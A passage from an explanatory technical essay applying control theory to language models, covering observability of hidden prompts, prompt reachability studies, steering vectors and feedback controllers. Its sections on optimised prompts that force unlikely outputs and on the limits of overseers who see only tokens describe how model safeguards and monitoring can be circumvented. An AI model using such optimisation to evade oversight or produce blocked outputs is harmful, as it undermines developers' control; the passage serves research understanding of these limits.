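Liu and colleagues then studied four kinds of model with something hidden from the user:

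- a fixed hidden prompt made of an ordinary token
- a fixed hidden prompt made of a vector that need not match any token
- a hidden memory of the model's previous step
- a hidden memory of all previous steps, in which older ones gradually fade

For the first two, they tried many hidden prompts, recorded up to 100 tokens of output, and looked for the largest group of prompts that produced identical text. For the memory models, they varied a hidden setting instead.

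| What is hidden | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 35% | 20% |
| Vector | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the previous step | about 80% | about 30% |

Models with a fading memory of all previous steps also failed to be observable. The text could have revealed the differences, since distinguishing 100 hidden prompts takes fewer than 7 bits and a single GPT-2 token can carry more than 15. The hidden prompts changed the activations, but often not enough to change the most likely token.

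Liu and colleagues made a language model easier to read by steering it. They optimised a user prompt to make the outputs differ as much as possible between hidden prompts. On GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, this reduced the largest group of indistinguishable tokens to about 1% of the total, though the prompt was made of vectors that an ordinary user couldn't type. A well-chosen question can reveal a difference in a language model that ordinary conversation doesn't. In a linear system, by contrast, the choice of input doesn't affect observability, because a reader who knows the input can subtract its effects.

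These results date from older models, but the theorems don't depend on a model's size. An overseer who has the weights and every token the model used can rerun it and recover all of its activations. An overseer who has only the tokens knows the state as Liu and colleagues define it, but not what the model computed from it. If the model also has hidden instructions, as commercial chatbots usually do, the overseer may not even know the state. Liu and colleagues also showed that a hidden prompt can leave the text unchanged at first and alter it later, so identical text doesn't guarantee identical behaviour later.

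### Reading and steering a single feature

An overseer may need to know only one thing about a state. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties for individual features. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A feature is anything measurable about the result, such as the height of the gripper or which object the robot picks up.

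A feature is observable at a layer if a single map $f$, from a permitted class, recovers its value from that layer's activations on every input. It is controllable to a target range if a single map $g$, also from a permitted class, changes the activations so that the feature lands in that range on every input. As with alignment maps, the choice of class matters because a powerful enough $f$ could compute the feature itself. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a linear observer, which reads the feature as $w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the average of the layer's activations. Their controller adds the smallest vector that brings this reading into range.

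For example, suppose $w = (3, 4)$, the current reading is 5 and the target is at least 10. The controller adds

$$u = (10 - 5)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2} = 5 \times \frac{(3, 4)}{25} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

which raises the reading by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. This is guaranteed to correct the reading, but not the robot's behaviour. The gender neuron in the earlier example was perfectly readable, and changing it did nothing.

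Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore tested reading and steering separately. Across four models, linear observers explained between 81% and 100% of the variance in the robot's current position, but recovered its upcoming movements less well. They then steered one of the models, π0.5, and counted how often the robot made the preferred choice. The wine-bottle task ran in simulation and the others on a real robot.

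| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Prompting | Earlier steering method | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Put banana, not fork, in blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Put glass, not plastic, in oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The perfect scores come from 50 attempts each, so by the $3/n$ rule the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. In the last two tasks, the researchers counted only whether the robot picked up the right object, not whether it finished the job. Directly capping the robot's movements also worked well for a simpler goal, limiting how high it lifts an object. Editing activations is more useful for a choice such as how to hold a mug, which no simple cap on movement can enforce.

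The definition of feature-controllability does not cover side effects. A robot that never moves would satisfy any upper limit on lifting, so Buurmeijer and colleagues measured task success separately. Their method also needs labelled examples to train an observer, and it offers no safety guarantee.

An overseer who waits for a clear reading of a system's state may be too late to steer it. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that how a robot will grasp an object may not be detectable early in a run, and that a later edit can't undo a choice the robot has already made.

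### Access without meaning

The analogy with control theory is weakest for a developer, who can read every activation directly. $C$ is then the identity matrix, so the observability matrix has full rank whatever $A$ is. Kalman described a system whose state variables can all be measured as having no constraint on its output. Every network is therefore observable to its developer in the control-theory sense, including the AlgZoo models that ARC can't yet explain. Controllability is just as easy to satisfy for an engineer who can overwrite any activation.

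The hard part for a developer is knowing what the numbers mean. With the cart, we chose position and velocity as variables before writing any equations. Suppose we had only two unlabelled screens, one showing position plus velocity and the other position minus velocity. The system would still pass the rank test, because an invertible change of coordinates leaves rank unchanged. But we couldn't say where the cart was until someone told us what the screens showed. A network's activations are like those screens, except that nobody has a list of what they show.

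Feature-observability deals with this by starting from a feature that people have already named and labelled, so it can't help with a feature that nobody has thought to look for.

On the four tests, control theory specifies the reader well, as someone who has certain sensors and knows the system's equations. It leaves out how much computation the reader needs, since outputs can determine a state that is very hard to work out from them. (Gramians measure effort and sensitivity, not computing time.) Systems with limited sensors or inputs can fail to be observable or controllable, and for linear systems, rank tests can check this with little computation. Someone who knows a linear system's state and equations can also predict its response to any future input. For a neural network, a local linear approximation supports such predictions only near the input where its slopes were measured.

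The original definitions remain useful for people with limited access. For a user who can choose tokens but can't set a model's activations, controllability includes the nontrivial question of whether some prompt can produce a given output.

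## Which outputs can a user make a model produce?

We can treat a conversation with a language model as a control problem. The state is the conversation so far, the input is whatever the user types next, and the output is the reply, or some measurement of it such as its length. Unlike the cart's state, this state grows with every token, and the user and the model take turns adding to it. The rank tests for linear systems don't apply, so researchers instead study the reachable set, which contains every output that some permitted input can produce from a given starting state.

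### Can a prompt reach anything?

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state. In a weak sense the user can, because a model that picks tokens at random from its probabilities could in principle produce any text. But most texts are extremely unlikely to appear, so Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable only if, for every target, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. They exclude gibberish by considering only "meaningful" sentences, which someone could put together from pieces of text on the internet.

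They conclude that chatbots are controllable, given three assumptions:

- The model is well trained, so it produces meaningful sentences and hardly any gibberish.
- It is attentive, so every token the user writes affects its reply.
- It maps meanings to meanings one to one, where a meaning is a set of sentences that count as equivalent. Every meaning is then the reply to some prompt.

The one-to-one assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Soatto and colleagues present it as a postulate and note that an exhaustive search could test it in theory but not in practice.

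They also prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a user to control the last few tokens of a conversation. The necessary condition is that, for any latest tokens and any possible next token, some earlier text leads to that next token. The sufficient condition is that, with all tokens but a particular one fixed, each possible next token results from exactly one choice of that token. Real models probably don't meet the sufficient condition, since swapping a word for a synonym often leaves the next token unchanged.

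Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful text. They first proved a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose part of the text is fixed and the user adds a prompt of $k$ tokens. The fixed text alone produces some output, and part of that output, $Y_\perp$, may be at right angles to the desired one. The prompt has to cancel this part, but each of its tokens can contribute at most a certain amount, $\gamma$. The target is therefore unreachable if

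$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\gamma$$

For example, if the part to cancel has length 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, no prompt of five or fewer tokens can cancel it. The theorem doesn't show that six tokens would be enough, and it covers one layer rather than a whole model.

Bhargava and colleagues used search algorithms to test three whole models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and looked for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token.

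| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

Among the evenly drawn target tokens that researchers could get a model to produce, unlikely ones didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. Four prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely. So a user may be able to make a model produce an output even if it's unlikely in ordinary use.

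These shares are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. The targets were single tokens, and steering a whole reply could be much harder.

### Estimating reachable sets by sampling

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) sample from a fixed range of requests, such as "write a story that is 30% formal", and record what the model produces. A search algorithm, by contrast, looks for any prompt that works, however strange. Their method treats the model as a black box, so it works for any generative model.

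They call the exchange a dialogue process. It starts from an opening $x_0$, the user supplies inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots$ over several turns, and a fixed rule turns the reply at turn $t$ into a measurement $y_t$. The reachable set from one opening, and the controllable set for all openings, are

$$\mathcal{R}_t(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some inputs } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_t = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal{R}_t(x_0)$$

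Suppose a user can get sentences of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words after the opening "Hi", and of 3, 5, 8 or 9 words after "Hello". If these are the only openings, the controllable set is 3, 5 and 8, the lengths the user can get after both. In practice, Cheng and colleagues only require a target to be reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of openings.

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so a model may never produce an output with a formality score of exactly one-third. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into bins and accept results within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target. With a tolerance of 0.1, a scale from 0 to 1 has 10 bins. They ignore any bin that the sampled requests reach with a probability below a threshold $p$.

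The number of samples they need follows from the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule, extended to several bins. If each of $N$ bins has a probability of at least $p$, the chance that $m$ independent samples miss any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ samples in any case. For 10 bins, with $p$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, the formula gives $\ln 0.005 / \ln 0.95 \approx 103.3$. After 104 conversations from one opening, we can be 95% confident of having hit every bin with a probability of at least 5%. With 100 bins we need only 149, but lowering $p$ to one in a thousand with 10 bins takes 5,296.

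To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues repeat this for $k$ random openings and keep only the bins that appear every time. They need

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the error from wrongly included bins and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. Their experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an overall confidence of 95%. If we give half of the remaining 5% to $\delta_C$, we need 64 openings. A target that only 90% of openings can reach has about a 0.1% chance of surviving all 64.

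The other half has to cover errors in 64 reachable sets, so each set can have only about a 0.04% chance of being wrong. This raises $m$ from 104 to 198, and the total to $64 \times 198 = 12{,}672$ conversations. The toolkit chooses the split that minimises the total. The bound on $m$ is somewhat conservative. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on one model and task, about 40 samples were enough, compared with the required 104.

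### Seldom controllable

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on simple requests and found that models were seldom controllable. In the main task, a user asks for a story with a certain level of formality, and a separate neural network scores the story's formality from 0 to 1. If the score isn't the one requested, the user reports both scores and asks again, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three language models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

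Feedback often made the models overshoot, but Qwen3-4B corrected itself well when asked for 25.65% formality, moving from 12.27% to 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it first produced 99.72%, and its next three replies scored between 99.62% and 99.64%, although it received the same complaint each time. All four replies were still within the 10-point tolerance.

A model's success on one task didn't predict its success on another. When asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B could cover 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18%, and Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model on formality, 7%. SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on average when asked for an odd or even number, but it wasn't controllable, because its performance depended on how the conversation opened.

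Larger Qwen3 models were more controllable, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

Image models also performed poorly. When asked for up to 20 objects on a white background, the best model was typically off by 3.5 objects. All the models tended to put objects in the centre, whatever position the prompt specified.

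A model can be controllable under the formal definition without producing what the user requests. The reachable set contains the values that appear across all requests, but it doesn't show whether a request for 30% saturation produces 30%. A model that ignored its user and chose at random could therefore meet the criterion. In a test of colour saturation, two image models met it by covering the whole range, yet the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore report measures of accuracy alongside coverage, and they describe saturation as not controllable in their main text.

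Judged by the four tests, GenCtrl does well at specifying who steers, because its user has to state the openings, the range of requests and the number of turns. Many models fail, and anyone who can query a model can check the result. The guarantee also covers new conversations drawn from the same openings and requests, but Cheng and colleagues warn that it doesn't transfer to others. Their language models had at most 14 billion parameters.

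### Reachable, but not by people

A prompt that exists is no use to someone who can't find it. Vafa and colleagues separate what a model can produce from what people can get out of it. Let $r$ be a user's satisfaction with an output. Then

$$r^*_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{user}} = \underbrace{(r^*_{\text{all}} - r^*_{\text{model}})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{user}})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

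where $r^*_{\text{all}}$ is the satisfaction from the best output imaginable, $r^*_{\text{model}}$ from the best the model can produce, and $r_{\text{user}}$ from the one the user gets. If these are 10, 9 and 5, a better model could add at most 1 point, while better steering of the existing model could add 4.

The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants. Vafa and colleagues solved this by generating an image with a model, showing it to a participant, and asking the participant to recreate it with the same model in five attempts. Because the target image came from that model, the model was capable of producing it.

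They ran this test on 10 image models with 277 people. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and said they would be very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first just 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Much of the improvement came from trying several times rather than learning how to steer. When a language model rewrote each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results, it achieved 52% of the human improvement in the same number of attempts. In 54% of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt fitted the target better than it fitted the image it had produced, so poor descriptions were not the main problem.

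In a similar test with five language models, people tried to recreate a rewritten news headline. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and later attempts were not reliably better than first ones. Participants couldn't use words that appeared only in the target headline, which stopped them from asking the model to repeat the target but also made the task harder than ordinary use.

People steered the model better when they could choose between images instead of rewriting prompts. Vafa and colleagues built a tool that offered variations on the current image, and trained it to suggest useful ones. The final image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for text prompts on the same model. The model could still produce the same set of images, so the gain came entirely from the new way of steering.

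### Missing the target and changing something else

The measure from Chang and colleagues separates miscalibration from side effects, so it shows what went wrong, which satisfaction scores don't. They applied it to text rewriting, scoring each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1.

Take just reading difficulty and formality. A text starts at (0.4, 0.4), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.8, 0.4). The model produces (0.7, 0.6). The overall steering error is the distance from the target:

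$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$$

The text moved 0.3 in the requested direction instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.2, which the user didn't request. To measure this side effect, Chang and colleagues divide 0.2 by the distance the text moved, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$, and get 0.55.

A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. Llama3.1-8B did this on 13% of the requests in one experiment. When Chang and colleagues trained it to minimise only side effects, the training nearly eliminated them but raised the average miscalibration from 0.99 to 1.46.

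Larger models were better at changing text by the requested amount, but not much better at avoiding changes the user didn't request. Even Llama3.3-70B had a median side effect of 0.72. It also did worse when a request went against a common pattern, such as that harder texts tend to be more formal. Its median error was 0.40 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.54 when the user wanted them to change in opposite directions. The formulas for measuring the two attributes don't require them to change together.

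More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped more. With four attempts, Llama3.1-8B had a lower median error (0.404) than GPT-4.1 with one (0.429). The smaller model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, but only rarely. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.03.

Reinforcement learning made good rewrites more common. In a simpler version of the task with two attributes, it cut Llama3.1-8B's average error from 0.30 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 from picking the best of 128 attempts. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, perhaps because the trained model no longer copied any texts unchanged.

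### Should every output be reachable?

Engineers usually want a machine to be fully controllable, but if a language model available to the public were fully controllable, anyone could make it produce anything, including harmful output. Soatto and colleagues drew this conclusion from their result and suggested that designers block certain states, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles.

A better target for an overseer has two parts. Let $G$ be the outputs that the overseer wants to make available, $H$ the outputs nobody should get, $U_{\text{auth}}$ the inputs open to authorised people, and $U_{\text{all}}$ the inputs open to anyone at all. Then for every starting point $x_0$,

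$$G \subseteq \mathcal{R}(x_0, U_{\text{auth}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H \cap \mathcal{R}(x_0, U_{\text{all}}) = \varnothing$$

The condition on $G$ is relatively easy to check. A single successful prompt proves that an output is reachable, and a study like Vafa and colleagues' can show whether authorised people manage to reach it. The condition must also limit side effects, or a model could meet every request while changing things nobody asked it to change.

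The condition on $H$ is much harder, because it covers every possible input. If GenCtrl divides outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, it needs only 72 samples to detect unsafe outputs that occur at least 5% of the time, but about 3.7 million to detect those that occur at a rate of one in a million. But an attacker searches for prompts that work, rather than sampling from a developer's list of typical requests. Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts by deliberate optimisation, and random sampling would almost never have produced them. Even if such a search fails, a prompt that it missed may still produce the output.

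If the model samples its tokens, the condition on $H$ also needs a probability threshold, because hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero. The threshold has to allow for repeated attempts. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion attempts. A filter outside the model can guarantee that strings on a fixed list never get through, but harmful outputs don't form a fixed list, and a filter that has to recognise harm can make mistakes.

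Finally, the target depends on distinguishing $U_{\text{auth}}$ from $U_{\text{all}}$. Text doesn't prove who wrote it, so a developer has to enforce the distinction outside the model, for instance by letting only authorised staff change its standing instructions. The developer also has to protect the weights, because anyone who has them can bypass prompts and edit the activations.

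## What do edits to activations control, and what do they leave uncontrolled?

An engineer who has a model's weights can change its activations while it runs, without having to find a prompt that works. The most common method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one layer. The engineer controls the edit exactly, but its effect on what the model writes is much harder to predict.

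### A difference of averages

To make a steering vector for formality, an engineer runs the model on some formal texts and some informal ones, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{formal}} - \bar h_{\text{informal}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{formal}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{informal}}$ are the two averages. While the model writes, the engineer replaces the layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at every token, where $\alpha$ is the strength. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 0), then $v = (2, 1)$, and a strength of 0.5 turns activations of (4, 2) into (5, 2.5).

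Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as being in English, but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the formal texts are also longer, the vector will push the model towards longer text as well as more formal text.

### Why independent concepts interfere

Steering vectors make sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and moving along that direction adds more of the concept regardless of the text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* also describes Park, Choe and Veitch's idea that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions under a suitable "causal inner product".

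An inner product is a rule for combining two vectors into a number, and two vectors are orthogonal if the result is zero. The usual rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives 1 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), so they are not orthogonal. But consider the rule

$$\langle x, y\rangle = x_1y_1 - x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 + 2x_2y_2$$

This product gives 0 for the same pair. If we read each concept by taking this product of its direction with the activations, a push along (1, 0) doesn't change the reading for (1, 1). A causal inner product is a rule chosen to give 0 for every pair of independent concepts.

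No such rule exists once concepts outnumber dimensions, because the limit on mutually perpendicular directions holds for every inner product. The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can be written in coordinates:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A push of size 1 along $a_1$ lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each. This interference is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three readings must too. Any push that raises the first reading by 1 therefore lowers the other two by a total of 1.

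In a large model, each overlap is smaller but there are many more of them. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push of size 1 along one of them typically changes the reading on each of the others by about 0.016. The squares of these changes add up to about 244, compared with 1 for the intended change. Training determines which features overlap, so an engineer who edits a finished model has to work around the existing overlaps.

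Crowding among features seems to matter in practice. *Look Before You Steer* measured how close each feature of a sparse autoencoder lies to its neighbours and used this to predict how much steering the feature needs for a fixed effect. The correlation reached a magnitude of 0.55 on Gemma-2 models but only 0.27 on a Llama model, so crowding explains only part of why some features need more steering than others.

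### Why one vector works on some prompts and not others

Under the cylindrical hypothesis, concepts are still directions, but they can overlap. For a given prompt, the axis is the difference between the model's current activations and those of a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The hypothesis treats the axis as the sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components at right angles to it cancel out.

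An engineer computes a steering vector from texts other than the prompt being steered, so the vector usually points somewhat away from that prompt's axis. The hypothesis summarises the stray part by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of this plane, the stray part helps the target concept appear, and in others it favours competing concepts.

The paper proves that the axis and the steering vector together don't determine which sectors help. For the three directions above, $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$, so concept strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same vector as strengths of 2, 1 and 1. Two prompts can therefore have the same axis even when different mixtures of concepts produce it.

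The researchers tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. As they gradually removed the stray part of the steering vector, the concept took a higher strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. Prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). Both results fit the hypothesis, but noisy measurements could also produce a correlation near zero. The evidence that steering depends on the prompt is stronger than the evidence for a cylinder.

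### Predicting failure from the first few words

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering works. They generated about 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer expressed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently.

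Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include strengths that were clearly too low or too high. Success became more common as the strength rose, then less common as the text started to break down. The best range differed greatly between concepts. Simple surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were harder to produce than styles or personas.

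Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. It compares the steered activations with those of the unmodified model on the same text, at several layers. For vectors made from differences of averages, it scored about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.72 on new ones, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. It was best at detecting excessive steering, and often misclassified successful steering as too weak.

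This doesn't contradict the proof about sectors, because the classifier also uses the model's response to the push. Simpler checks can also help. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the model's final output step directly to internal vectors, which gives a score for each word in the vocabulary. Across five models, this measure correlated with how steerable different concepts were, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.91.

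An engineer can use such predictions to choose a steering strength or abandon a bad attempt early. When Fan and colleagues used their classifier to choose up to 20 strengths to try, they found a successful one almost as often as an exhaustive search did and generated about 11% as many tokens. The method can find a strength that works if one exists, but it can't steer a concept for which no strength works.

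### Does successful steering prove understanding?

If adding a vector makes a model more formal, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is how the model represents formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. Their theorem concerns small pushes, whose effects are nearly linear. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the model's output scores with respect to the activations at the steered layer. Steering changes the scores by about $\alpha Jv$. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

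$$J(v + c\,v_0) = Jv \quad \text{for every number } c$$

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, and no test of the outputs can single out $v$.

Suppose a model's output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4) to the activations raises this sum by 1, so the three vectors are interchangeable for steering. But they can give different readings of the same activations. If the activations are (3, −1), their dot product with the first vector is 3 and with the second is −1.

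Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made steering vectors from 50 pairs of prompts, added random directions at right angles to them, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and values under 0.2 are negligible by convention.

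They also compared each vector with a second one, made from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two were up to 123 degrees apart, but $d$ never exceeded about 0.25. This is striking if both vectors steered the trait strongly, but two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores.

The experiments support the theorem less directly than they seem to, because a direction perpendicular to $v$ can still change the output. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular direction as long as $v$, Qwen's output scores often moved about as far as steering had moved them (the distances for formality were 41 and 44). They emphasise that this shift was 27% to 53% smaller than when they replaced $v$ with a random vector. But replacing $v$ also removes its effect, so even in a model equally sensitive to every direction, adding a perpendicular direction would cause a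 shift about 29% smaller than replacing $v$ would. On Qwen it was 27% to 33% smaller. The added directions probably changed the output without changing the trait that the classifiers measured.

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they estimated the invisible directions from how activations vary, not from $J$. Full equivalence would also require a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. In the first XOR network, for instance, a small change to the second neuron's input has no effect while the neuron is off, but changes the output while it is on.

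Even so, their main conclusion holds. They call the limitation "representational, not functional", meaning that steering can change behaviour without showing what a direction represents. As with circuits, several explanations can pass the same test. Successful steering shows only that pushing activations in this direction has this effect on these prompts. To show that the model itself uses the direction for formality, researchers would also need evidence that its activations move along it when the formality of ordinary text changes, and that later layers respond to that movement.

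### Correcting the push at each layer

An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard whether the activations already express the concept or not. Control engineers handle this kind of problem with feedback, which adjusts the push to the remaining error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply a standard industrial design, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and treat the model's layers as time steps:

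$$u_k = g_1 r_k + g_2\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + g_3\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

Here $u_k$ is the push at layer $k$, and $r_k$ is the gap that remains between the average activations on the two sets of texts after steering the earlier layers. The three constants $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ set the weight of each term. Suppose the gaps along one direction are 4, 3 and 2 at layers 0, 1 and 2, and the constants are 1, 0.05 and 0.01. The push at layer 2 is then

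$$2 + 0.05 \times (4 + 3) + 0.01 \times (2 - 3) = 2.34$$

Ordinary steering uses only the first term. Its push shrinks as the gap shrinks, so a steady disturbance can stop it from closing the gap completely. The second term keeps growing while a gap persists, and the third reduces the overshoot this can cause.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average gap stays bounded if the layers don't amplify errors too much. The second term also cancels the part of the disturbance that a push at the previous layer can counteract, but not the rest. The guarantee applies to an average over training texts, so it doesn't cover individual new prompts or what the model writes.

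On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. The best earlier method reduced them to 0.68% and 1.21%, but the difference between the two methods on Gemma2-2B was within the variation between runs. With PID steering, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 percentage points on Gemma2-2B and 0.8 on Llama3-8B.

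Engineers compute these PID vectors in advance, so they don't respond to the prompt. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore call the method effectively "open-loop". Their own controller takes a reading at each layer as the model runs:

$$u = (\beta^* - v^\top z)\,K v$$

Here $z$ is the layer's activations, $v^\top z$ is the current reading along the steering direction $v$, and $\beta^*$ is the target reading. The matrix $K$ comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical method that minimises the sum of squared errors and squared pushes over the remaining layers.

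With a single number and one layer left, we can find the push by hand. Suppose the reading is 2 and the target is 5, and the layer would turn the shortfall of 3 into 3.6. After a push of $u$, the shortfall is $3.6 - u$. If errors and pushes count equally, the regulator minimises

$$(3.6 - u)^2 + u^2$$

The answer is $u = 1.8$, which corresponds to $K = 0.6$ and halves the final shortfall. Removing the shortfall completely would take a push twice as large, which is more likely to disturb something else.

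Calculating $K$ requires each layer's slopes, which depend on the prompt. Skifstad and colleagues found the slopes similar enough across prompts to calculate $K$ once and reuse it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, slopes from random prompts scored about 0.8 in the early and late layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the middle layers, even slopes from prompts on the same topic scored about 0.5.

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the reading $v^\top z$ and its target. The limit adds the initial error to the errors from treating each layer as linear, and accounts for how later layers magnify or shrink them. Using it requires knowing how far each layer departs from linear. They estimated this from the largest departures in a sample, and the limit held in 10 test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but the departures on another prompt could be larger than those estimates. Even with exact values,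 the theorem would cover the reading, but not whether the text is toxic or true.

The measured gains were large. The table shows results before and after steering. The MMLU scores are from the truthfulness experiments.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Truthfulness × informativeness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 48.6% → 67.8% | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 46.2% → 63.6% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
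| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 53.2% → 76.3% | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 55.3% → 84.7% | 82.8% → 75.4% |

Steering for truthfulness lowered MMLU scores by about 7 percentage points on the two Qwen models. A controller that tracks one reading does not directly protect general knowledge. Penalising large pushes helps only indirectly, since a small push in the wrong direction can still do harm.

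### Compared with asking

These toxicity and truthfulness tests compared the controllers with other ways of editing activations, not with prompting the model to behave differently. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They did not test the PID controller or the regulator. They measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety, among other things.

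Any activation-editing method that made the model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model. A language model scored concept expression, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The figures are changes from the unmodified model's scores.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
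|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| A-PSR (learned vectors, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

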